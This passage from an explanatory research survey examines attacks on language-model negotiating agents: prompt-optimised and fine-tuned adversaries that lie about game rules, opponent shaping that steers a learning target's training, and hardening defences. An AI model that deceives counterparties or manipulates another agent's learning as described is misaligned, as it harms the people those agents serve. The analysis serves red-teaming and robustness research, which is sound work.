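Other researchers have separated the two kinds of attack. *Magentic Marketplace* tested psychological tactics, such as appeals to authority and loss aversion, separately from basic and strong prompt injections. Gemini-2.5-Flash was generally resistant but somewhat vulnerable to the strong injections. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), which tests pricing agents, defines an attack in which the attacker may reformat or reorder market data or add commentary, but may not tell the agent what to do. A profit-driven search under a similar rule would show how much an opponent can gain by bargaining alone.

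An easier check would be to replay the winning attacks after changing what the target knows. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to diagnose negotiating agents, which bargain with a simulated counterpart that has a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and bargaining stance. It then replays the same episodes with these facts revealed, and the change in earnings shows how much the agent lost by not knowing them. For Wang and colleagues' targets, the useful fact would be that the opponent's messages carry no authority over the rules. If the losses disappeared once a target knew this, the cause would be misplaced trust, while any losses that remained would point to poor bargaining.

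### Hardening the targets with rules

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the targets. They selected bargaining, trade and provision-point games in which the target had lost money, and auctions in which the attacker had earned at least 25. They showed these games to the target model, had it summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the rules at the start of its prompt, leaving its weights unchanged. The hardened target then faced the same attacker again.

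| Target | Average surplus in bargaining before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

In bargaining, all six targets went from a loss to a small gain. The targets' average surplus also became positive in trade and the provision-point game. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game, but it could still have earned 24 in every game.

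The intervals for these improvements contain the right numbers but look too narrow. Thirteen losses of about 20 and seven zeros would alone give GPT-5.2's earlier average a margin of about 4.6 points either way, but the printed margin for its improvement is only 1.6. An improvement of 22.4 points is clear with either margin.

A few lines of software could achieve much of the improvement by rejecting any deal below cost, which would guarantee every target at least zero points whatever the opponent wrote. For GPT-OSS-120B, this accounts for 25 of the 32 points gained. The other seven are the better measure of what the rules added, and they are well short of the 20 points an even split would bring.

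Qwen3-32B's result suggests that a hardened target can still bargain badly. The printed interval for its improvement has zero width, which would make sense if the target earned exactly 5 points in every hardened game. In that case, the attacker still took 35 of the 40 points of surplus, compared with 21 before the search. The rules would have stopped Qwen3-32B from accepting a loss without making it much better at negotiating.

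General advice had a similarly limited effect in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*. The benchmark scores a negotiator from 0 (the other side captures all the available value) to 1 (the negotiator captures it all). Telling buyers to gather information and push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 and barely changed GPT-4.1's. All the models still scored at or near zero in price negotiations. On the same scale, Wang and colleagues' hardened targets would score between 0.04 and 0.23, counting failed negotiations as zero.

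Rules also depend on which attacks their writers know about. Huang and colleagues warn that people who write defensive prompts from intuition will miss attacks that no human would fall for. Rules based on real failures avoid part of this problem, since nobody has to imagine the attacks, but they cover only the weaknesses found by a search of about 50 prompts. Rules that make a target more suspicious could also make it reject honest offers. Wang and colleagues don't report how the hardened targets fared against the original, unoptimised opponent, which would have been a simple check.

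The attackers in the table had no chance to adapt to the rules, but a real counterparty could keep searching. Wang and colleagues say that most hardened targets also did well against newly optimised attackers, while a minority of cases needed further rounds of hardening. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures.

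## A language model fine-tuned to exploit another

Wang and colleagues improved their attacker by rewriting its instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead, so an attacker can learn from thousands of games without anyone having to put the lessons into words. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model against two frozen ones. They also trained agents meant to resist this kind of exploitation, then trained a new adversary against those agents. The target itself played in every training game because they used no learner model.

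### One round of Trust-and-Split

The attacks take place in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed so that players must communicate to do well. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player receives a private hand (rock, paper or scissors), and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. A player who holds paper doesn't know whether it is the winning hand, because paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

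Each player sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals p₁ and p₂ add up to ten or less, both players get what they proposed. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion:

coins for player 1 = 10 × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

The game then reveals both hands and both proposals, so a player can respond in the next round to a lie or a greedy demand.

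Suppose Alice holds scissors and Bob holds paper. Alice has the winning hand, so the coins are worth ten times as much to her.

| What happens | Alice proposes | Bob proposes | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth and Bob leaves her the coins | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both tell the truth but Bob demands everything | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Bob claims to hold rock and Alice believes him | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

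Bob earns nothing in the first case, but he can expect the same generosity when he has the winning hand. In a single round, demanding all ten coins is always best, because a larger proposal brings more coins whatever the other player does. Each player has the winning hand half the time on average, which gives these payoffs per round:

| Play | Adversary | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and leave the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
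| Both always demand ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Target cooperates, adversary is honest but always demands ten | 52.5 | 25 |
| Target cooperates, adversary always demands ten and its lies always succeed | 55 | 0 |

A player who always demands ten coins gets at least five of them, so the security value is 27.5 points per round. The table also shows that the adversary earns only 5 more points per round from perfect deception than from honest cooperation, while the target earns 50 fewer.

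### Training on the adversary's own return

The adversary is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights. Piche and colleagues trained it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and add a small correction to each large weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 32, and training adjusts only these thin matrices. A saved adapter is roughly 0.1 percent of the model's size.

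The training method is a policy gradient. After each batch of games, it changes the adapter in the direction

Σ A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where s_t is what the adversary had seen by round t, a_t is what it wrote, and π is the probability it gave to writing that. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the adapter must change to make the same words more likely. The advantage A_t measures how much better than usual the adversary did from round t onward. If A_t is positive, the words of that round become more likely, and if it is negative, they become less likely. Only the adversary's own points count.

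"Better than usual" requires a baseline. A2C uses a second network to provide it, but such networks have tended to be unstable with language models. Piche and colleagues instead play groups of games with the same random seed, which fixes the random draws, so every game in a group has the same hands in the same rounds. The baseline for each game is the adversary's average earnings in the other games in its group. If the adversary earns 300, 320, 260 and 280 points from a given round onward in four games, its advantage is 320 − 280 = 40 in the second game and 260 − 300 = −40 in the third.

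Without the shared seed, differences in score would mostly reflect luck, because the same honest play earns 100 points with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one. Some noise remains because the target's wording is also partly random and the games in a group diverge by the later rounds. The method may therefore compare a game in which the target has become hostile with games in which it is still friendly.

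### Attacks on GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B

In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the adversary trained against GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The adversary played badly at first and earned less than its target. After about 150 training steps of 64 games each, or about 9,600 games, it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. The prompt search of Wang and colleagues would need far fewer games.

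The latest version adds GPT-OSS-120B, the model that lost the most to Wang and colleagues' attackers. Exploitation of this model began after about 50 steps, or 3,200 games, and Piche and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds. They ran the GPT-5 nano attack only once, because of its cost and OpenAI's rate limits. That run took about 56 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees. It shows that the attack can work against GPT-5 nano, but not how reliably training finds it.

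Both adversaries learned to misstate which hand wins. In one published exchange, the adversary tells GPT-5 nano that scissors beats rock and proposes a division that gives itself the larger share, and GPT-5 nano agrees. GPT-5 nano could have rejected the false claim without knowing anything about its opponent, because it is common knowledge that rock beats scissors. The lie resembles the false notices about the rules that Wang and colleagues' attackers sent.

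GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that its opponent might be deceiving it. Piche and colleagues ran both targets at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. A run at high effort would show whether more reasoning helps a target detect the deception.

Piche and colleagues also trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families through self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. These models became greedy too, but in Trust-and-Split they still told the truth about their hands while demanding all the coins, probably because lying gains nothing against an opponent that demands ten coins regardless of the message. The frozen targets did change their proposals in response to messages, so lying to them earned more points. An adversary trained only in self-play could therefore have missed the weakness that training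 against the actual target exposed.

Under the payoffs in the table, an honest adversary that demands everything from a cooperative target already leads by 52.5 to 25, so the widening gap in rewards does not show how much the lies contributed. Replaying the attack with the same proposals but truthful messages would separate the effect of the lies from that of the greedy proposals.

### Fine-tuned bargainers when losses are impossible

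A second experiment removes the kind of mistake that made the results of Wang and colleagues hard to interpret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3-30B buyer against a seller running on a frozen copy of the same model. If the seller offers to sell below its cost, the software intercepts the offer, so the buyer cannot profit from a seller that accepts a loss. When a deal is possible, the buyer's reward is

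R = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

which is its share of the surplus. It gets zero if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget.

The buyer's average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766 on 128 products it had not seen in training. In completed deals, its share of the surplus rose from 24 to 84 percent. The frozen seller still never lost money.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while its negotiations often broke down. It then raised its opening offers somewhat, and later lowered them again without losing deals. In one example, it had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and bought at $30 after telling the seller it could go no higher.

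Some of this skill carried over to a seller the buyer had not trained against, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.408 against this seller, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. They also give 0.408 as the trained buyer's share in completed deals. Both figures can't be right, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If the share is correct, the reward is closer to 0.31. Either way, the buyer did much worse than against the seller it had trained on, although a stronger seller would explain part of the drop.

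Training models for profit seems to encourage deception more generally. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries while a third model rated their honesty. Models that had not been fine-tuned already misled their opponents, but to little effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a seller who knew both sides' limits against a buyer who knew only its own, it captured just 29 percent of the surplus. Fine-tuning on profit made the agents better bargainers and less honest. When both sides were trained together, they became so aggressive that their combined gains fell below those of the untrained models.

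### Training agents to reciprocate

To build a target that is harder to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly to influence how the other player's policy changes.

Duque and colleagues assume that the other player tries to maximise its own return and picks a move more often the more that move is worth to it. An agent can then make a move more common by making it more profitable for the other player. Suppose the other player made a move in round k that was good for the agent. The agent would like to see this move again, so it should treat the other player well in the rounds after k. If the move was bad for the agent, it should treat the other player badly. Adding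 up these effects over all earlier rounds gives a new quantity to use in the policy gradient in place of the agent's own advantage:

C_t = A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

- A¹_t is the agent's own advantage in round t, as in ordinary training.
- A²_t is the other player's advantage in the same round, so it is positive if the other player did better than in the comparison games.
- The sum over k adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, and is positive if the dealings have gone well for the agent so far.
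- γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes older rounds count for less.
- β sets the strength of the added term. If β is zero, this is ordinary training on the agent's own return.

The product of the last two advantages creates reciprocity. It favors actions that help the other player if the past was good, and actions that hurt them if the past was bad, because the sum is then negative.

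The numbers from Trust-and-Split show how this can outweigh greed. Take an agent with the losing hand, facing a player who demands ten coins. Leaving the coins to that player instead of also demanding ten costs the agent 5 points and brings the other player 50. If half of the comparison games went each way, cooperating has an advantage of −2.5 points for the agent and +25 for the other player. Piche and colleagues divide rewards by 100 and use β = 2 and γ = 0.96 in this game. If the only earlier round gave the agent an advantage of +25 points, and later rounds are ignored, then

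C = −0.025 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.25 × (0.96 × 0.25) ≈ +0.09

so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −25 points, C is about −0.14, and training makes cooperation less likely. Without the added term, C would be −0.025 in both cases, and the agent would drift toward demanding everything.

If the strength β is too small, the agents become greedy, as in ordinary training. If it is too large, they can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, which benefits neither player. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play. The same model plays both sides, but in half the games its opponent is a saved earlier version, which keeps the opponents varied.

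*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also extends the formula to larger groups by replacing the other player's advantage with the sum of all the other players' advantages.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs and ten rounds as in the earlier example, the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. A similar pattern appears in Trust-and-Split. In one published game, Bob demands ten coins in round six even though he has the losing hand. Alice, the trained agent, does the same to him in round seven. Bob leaves her the coins in round eight, and she cooperates again in round nine.

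To measure the agents' performance, Piche and colleagues trained two other kinds of player. "Defectors" learned from their own points alone, and "cooperators" learned from the sum of both players' points.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Defectors with each other | 27.5 |
| Cooperators with each other | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment agents with each other | 41.6 |
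| Advantage Alignment agent against a defector | 26.2 for the agent, 30.0 for the defector |

The 41.6 is an average over eight training runs. In six, the model learned to cooperate, and in two it ended up demanding everything. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues trace the failed runs to a growing numerical mismatch between the software that generates the text and the software that trains the model on it. Once both players always demand ten coins, however, the method itself can't return them to cooperation. They are in a Nash equilibrium, and Duque and colleagues prove that the method's added term contributes nothing there.

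Against defectors, the agents earned 1.3 points per round less than their security value. They lost little by being willing to cooperate, since a cooperator who never retaliates would earn about 25 and the defector would earn 52.5.

### An adversary that learned to cooperate

Defectors are ready-made opponents, and the earlier experiments with poker and rock-paper-scissors showed that such opponents can miss many weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new adversary against them, rewarding it only for its own points. The adversary learned to cooperate with these agents, whereas the other adversaries had learned to exploit GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that the Advantage Alignment agents are robust even against an opponent trained to exploit them.

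An earlier version of the paper tested only six of the eight training runs, selected for their high joint payoffs, so its result described agents that had already learned to cooperate. Anyone who repeated the procedure had about a one in four chance of getting an agent that hadn't. The latest version reports all eight runs, which represents the method more fairly, but the average now includes two targets that, like the player who always defects, are hard to exploit only because they never cooperate.

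The search for weaknesses was also narrow. Piche and colleagues used one learning algorithm and one compute budget, about 12 hours on a single H100 per run. The adversary had to find a trick by chance before training could reinforce it, and the one that attacked GPT-5 nano needed about 150 steps to come out ahead. A longer search, or one that started from the adversary that had already learned to lie to GPT-5 nano, would have been a harder test. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they have no worst-case guarantee.

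The payoffs might have led even an unlimited search for profit to cooperation. Against a target that plays tit-for-tat, honest cooperation earns 50 points per round. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the adversary could do better by cheating in the last round, but the gain is at most 5 points on average in a game worth 500. A learner could easily overlook a 1 percent improvement, and an adversary that found it would still look like a cooperator on a chart of average rewards. The result is good evidence that the agents make greed unprofitable, but it is weak evidence about whether they believe lies.

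An adversary rewarded for the target's losses would have had a reason to find out whether it could exploit the target by lying. Suppose the target plays tit-for-tat and believes whatever it hears about the hands. The adversary claims to have the winning hand in every round and always demands ten coins. The claim is true in about half the rounds, and a cooperative player would have made the same demand in those rounds, so the target retaliates only after the rounds in which the claim was false.

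This target earns nothing in the rounds when it cooperates and 27.5 points on average when it retaliates. Over ten rounds, it averages about 12 points per round, less than half its security value. The adversary would average about 43, less than the 50 it could earn by cooperating, so a profit-seeking adversary would have no reason to learn this policy.

A target that never forgave the first false claim would do better, earning about 22 points per round. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained are probably closer to this target, since defectors earned only 30.0 against them but would have earned about 41 against strict tit-for-tat. But those defectors came from self-play, where agents told the truth about their hands. Piche and colleagues also manually checked that the agents could cope with different ways of describing a hand, which is useful but doesn't test how they respond to false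 descriptions.

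## Shaping a language model while it trains

Piche and colleagues used opponent shaping to train agents that resist exploitation. An adversary can use the same idea against a learning target, whose weights change as a result of its dealings. Suppose a company fine-tunes its purchasing agent every month on that month's deals. A supplier could accept poor terms for a few months if this taught the agent a habit that later earned the supplier more than it had lost. The plan would fail against a frozen target, which carries nothing over from one episode to the next.

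### Looking one update ahead

Research on shaping usually starts from a naive learner, a player that treats the other player as fixed and adjusts its own policy to earn more:

θ₂ ← θ₂ + η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the shaper's and the target's policies, V₂ is the target's expected payoff, ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the target's learning rate.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, known as LOLA, that takes this update into account. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the target as it is now. LOLA tries to increase its payoff after the target's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂). Since the update itself depends on θ₁, LOLA can differentiate through it and calculate how a change in its own policy would alter what the target learns. For small updates,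 it moves θ₁ in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies the shaper's gain from a change in the target's policy by the shaper's influence on that change.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. This amounts to giving everyone 1 point per round and letting each player pay 1 point to give the other 3. The target cooperates with probability x in every round. The shaper cooperates with probability r if the target cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Leaving out the first round, their average payoffs are

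target = 1 + 3rx − x

shaper = 1 + 3x − rx

The target's gradient is 3r − 1, so it learns to cooperate if r is above one third and to defect if r is below. An ordinary learner in the shaper's place would follow only its own gradient, −x, and would lower r until the target stopped cooperating. LOLA adds η × (3 − r) × 3 to this gradient. If x = 0.5, r = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the total is −0.5 + 0.84 = +0.34, so the shaper raises r and becomes more likely to reward cooperation.

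The example also shows how a shaper can exploit a learner. Once the target always cooperates, the shaper can lower r to just above one third. The shaper then earns almost 3.67 points per round, while the target earns barely more than 1, about the same as under mutual defection.

Foerster and colleagues used a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection pays −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, which was still more than naive learners earned against each other.

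LOLA needs to know a lot about the target, including its parameters, payoffs and learning rate. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the target's moves. In a game where cooperation means collecting coins of one's own color, two LOLA players with access to each other's parameters cooperated about 80 percent of the time, and two that relied on estimates cooperated about 60 percent of the time. As *COLA* (2022) points out, the learning rate that LOLA assumes may also differ from the target's real one. In the example above, assuming η = 0.05 instead of 0.1 changes the total from +0.34 to −0.08, so the shaper would become less cooperative.

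### Treating the target's training as one long game

LOLA also considers only the target's next update, whereas the supplier's plan takes months to pay off. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced a method, M-FOS, that covers a whole sequence of updates. It has two levels. In the inner game, shaper and target play an episode, after which the target learns from it. In the outer game, each of these episodes is a single step, and the shaper maximises its total over all of them:

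G = u(φ₁, π₁) + u(φ₂, π₂) + … + u(φ_E, π_E)

π_(k+1) = U(π_k, episode k)

φ_k and π_k are the shaper's and the target's policies in episode k, u is the shaper's payoff in that episode, and U is the target's learning algorithm. The shaper's move in the outer game is its choice of φ_k.

The target's policy changes but U does not, so the adversary again faces an ordinary single-player problem, with the target's current policy as part of the state. The adversary doesn't need a formula for U, because it can learn by trial and error which early episodes lead to profitable later ones.

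According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, while two M-FOS agents that train against each other learn to reciprocate.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaced M-FOS's two-level architecture with a single recurrent network called SHAPER. The network needs two kinds of memory. "History" is what has happened within the current episode, which a player needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. "Context" is what has happened across episodes, which indicates how the target is changing. SHAPER receives history as input and stores context in its internal state, which it keeps when a new episode begins.

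### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. The earlier algorithms fit such models poorly. LOLA's second derivatives are noisy when a learner has to estimate them from play. M-FOS needs an outer agent that sets the policy of an inner one, which is hard to scale to a model with billions of weights. SHAPER depends on a recurrent network's internal state, which the transformers behind current language models don't have.

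The ShapeLLM method puts both kinds of memory into the prompt. The shaper reads the rules, the payoffs, the result of the last round, and a tally of all earlier results, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The tally carries over from one episode to the next, so the shaper can see indirectly that the target's behavior is changing. Unlike a full transcript, the tally stays short however many rounds the players complete.

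The target's prompt contains only the rules, the payoffs and the previous round. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model with about two billion parameters. Each chooses an action by writing a single token, such as "C" or "D", and is penalized for writing anything else.

Both players train small adapters by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the model's choices. The target updates after every episode of 20 rounds, using five games played in parallel, and tries to earn more within an episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes and tries to earn more over all five. This longer horizon gives the shaper a reason to sacrifice some earnings to influence the target's later play.

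### Payoffs with and without a shaper

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. In the baseline, both players are naive learners. The table gives average points per round with 95 percent intervals, over five training runs for the shaper and either five or ten for the baseline.

| Game | Baseline, each player | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 3.96 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
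| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03, ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | −0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Chicken | 2.00 ± 0.58 | 2.98 ± 0.01 | 1.01 ± 0.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 ± 0.52 | 3.96 ± 0.02 | 3.96 ± 0.02 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 5.88 ± 0.03 | 2.86 ± 0.02 |

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and may swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both get 2 if both swerve, and both lose 5 if neither does. Baseline pairs settled on one driver swerving, but which one varied between runs. When the target played against a shaper, the target was always the one who swerved.

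Shaping raised both players' payoffs in the last two games. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Nine in ten baseline pairs settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gets 6 points instead of 3 when both players cooperate, and the target's payoffs are unchanged. The target could still gain in any single round by defecting, but it learned to cooperate almost all the time.

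Fixed scripts might have produced three of these five results. If a player always goes straight in Chicken, a naive learner should learn to swerve, which gives the script 3 points and the learner 1. If a player always hunts stag, the learner does best to hunt stag too. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma above, the target learns to cooperate against tit-for-tat (r = 1). A naive learner is a weak baseline opponent in these games because it adapts to the target, while the scripts succeed because their strategies stay fixed.

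No such script explains the result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the shaper's average of 3.96 is more than tit-for-tat or a fixed extortion strategy could earn. Each act of cooperation takes 1 point from the player who cooperates and gives the other player 3, so the cooperation rates can be calculated from the two players' averages. The target cooperated in about 99.8 percent of rounds and the shaper in about 3 percent.

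The target could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by defecting. It probably failed to learn this because it hardly ever defected. At 99.8 percent cooperation, only about one in four updates has a defection in its 100 rounds of training data, which gives PPO very little to learn from. During training, the shaper reduced its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, then let it decline slowly. The steady period may have kept the target cooperating until it had almost stopped exploring.

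Garcia Segura and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they listed the actions in reverse order. Both players then started by cooperating about 99 percent of the time, and in some runs neither policy changed. They solved this by adding a training term that rewards varied choices, and the shaper then earned 3.99.

To check whether the tally alone could explain the shaper's success, they also gave a naive learner a tally of the current episode. It still earned only 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies. Papernotes' *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a summary of the version presented at ICLR 2026, adds that shaping in the prisoner's dilemma failed without the memory of earlier episodes, and that it also worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, another small model.

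Each shaper's final score comes from games against the same target it trained with. The players apparently started from scratch only at the beginning of training, then carried their weights over from trial to trial through hundreds of five-episode trials. Pairing a trained shaper with a fresh copy of the target would show whether the shaper had learned a reusable way to steer a learner or had only found a strategy that was profitable with this one.

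### Weight updates and adaptation in context

Testing a target while it learns can reveal whether training could give it new weaknesses, while testing a frozen target measures only those it already has. The baseline model learned to defect in every round, so a tester who froze it at that point would find nothing to exploit. The same starting model, trained in the same way but against a shaper, ended up cooperating with a player who almost always defected. A tester could detect that weakness by freezing the model after training, but would not learn beforehand that the training could be steered this way.

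The danger applies when developers fine-tune an agent on its own dealings. Most language-model agents instead adapt in context, reading the history of the current conversation while their weights stay the same, but an opponent can steer them too. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that sequence models trained against a varied set of co-players learned to adapt to each one within an episode, which also left them open to extortion.

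An adversary trained against a frozen target can discover this kind of steering, as the profit-maximising trustee trained by Dezfouli and colleagues did. Greater size does not reliably protect a model either. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), Qwen2.5 models played a seeker-hider game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. The 3-billion-parameter model scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored lower in both roles, at −13.0 and −16.1.

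Steering in context ends when the conversation does, but a change in the weights remains and can affect how the agent treats everyone else. If an agent with frozen weights keeps notes between deals, steering can persist through the notes, so a tester should treat all deals since the notes were last erased as a single episode.

A shaper also needs to play enough of the target's training games. In these experiments, the target played nobody else. Suppose instead that the target in the simplified prisoner's dilemma meets the shaper in a fraction s of its games. In the rest, it meets players who ignore what it does, and it cannot tell its opponents apart. Its gradient is then 3rs − 1, so even a shaper that always rewards cooperation needs more than a third of the target's games to teach it to cooperate. A large supplier might account for that share of a purchasing agent's interactions, but one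 customer among thousands would not.

### Would a different learner be shaped in the same way?

Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the target's learning algorithm fixed but changed the letters that stood for the actions, which gave them targets that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. The shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in all three cases, though they had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative targets. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's earnings fell to 3.50, which is still more than players earn from mutual cooperation.

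They also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and often for each target. The shaper never saw the target's weights, but finding settings that worked required running the target's training repeatedly. A real counterparty would usually get only one attempt, unless it could build a good copy of the target and practice on that.

A target that explored more would probably be harder to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, because it would keep discovering that defection earns more against a defector. A higher learning rate could make the target easier or harder to exploit. If the target learns very slowly, the shaper gains little from early generosity within its five episodes, so it has less reason to be generous. A fast learner is easier to lure into cooperation, but it may stop cooperating sooner once the shaper begins to defect.

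These effects are hard to separate in matching pennies. Naive learners settled on predictable play at the usual learning rate, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the target's rate to a tenth of that for this game. This made the shaper's learning rate more than twice the target's, compared with only a tenth of the target's in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper may have won nearly every round partly because it could adapt to the target faster than the target could change. A naive learner with the shaper's learning rate would have been a useful control.

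Experiments with much smaller policies suggest that some shaping carries over to other learners. LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive gradient learner, but it had the highest average return in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, which included Q-learners and other algorithms. In matching pennies, it finished near the middle.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a learning algorithm more directly in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a network as an agent's update rule, which computes changes to the agent's policy from only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They then froze the rule while the agent's policy kept changing, and trained an exploiter to earn as much as possible over the agent's whole learning lifetime. They added the exploiter to the rule's training opponents, trained the rule further, and repeated the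 process for six rounds.

In a repeated matrix game, an agent's policy can consist of just five probabilities, so researchers can simulate its whole course of learning thousands of times. For a language model, each repetition is a complete fine-tuning run. A developer could still test a few combinations of algorithm and learning rate before letting an agent learn from its own deals. Theorists have proved limits on what an opponent can gain against some simple learning rules, but for fine-tuned language models, developers so far have only experiments to rely on.

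## Exploiting pricing and bidding algorithms

Theorists have proved how much an informed opponent can gain against some algorithms that learn to set prices or bids, so before training an adversary, a tester knows roughly what it could achieve. The proofs rely on regret, the difference between what a player could have earned by choosing differently and what it earned.

### Regret and what it leaves out

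Suppose a target chooses one of several actions in each of T rounds. Let i_t be its choice in round t, and let r(i, t) be the reward that action i would have brought in that round. Its regret is

regret = max over i of Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(i_t, t)

where both sums run over all rounds. This is the amount by which the best single action, played throughout, would have beaten the target's actual play. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so in a long game the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

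Regret takes the opponent's moves as given, which is a serious omission in a repeated game, where those moves depend on what the player did earlier. A player who defects ten times against tit-for-tat has zero regret, because defection was always the better reply to the moves tit-for-tat actually made. But the player earns 14 points, when cooperation would have earned 30.

Many no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose past total is well behind. If σ(i, t) is the total that action i would have earned up to round t, a γ-mean-based algorithm chooses i with probability at most γ whenever

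σ(i, t) < σ(j, t) − γT

for some other action j. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, an action that trails by more than 10 points gets at most a 1 percent chance. Common versions of multiplicative weights, EXP3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader, three standard learning algorithms, are mean-based.

Swap regret is a stricter standard. It allows a different replacement for each action, so the target has to ask, for example, whether it would have done better to play B every time it played A. If π is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action,

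swap regret = max over π of Σ [ r(π(i_t), t) − r(i_t, t) ]

An algorithm with low swap regret always has low regret too, since π may replace every action with the same one.

### Building up a misleading history

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares an adversary's earnings with the payoff of a leader who commits first. The leader announces a mixture of actions, and the other player picks its best reply. The most the leader can earn per round this way is called the Stackelberg value, V. A shop that posts a price, for example, is a leader. V is never lower than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher.

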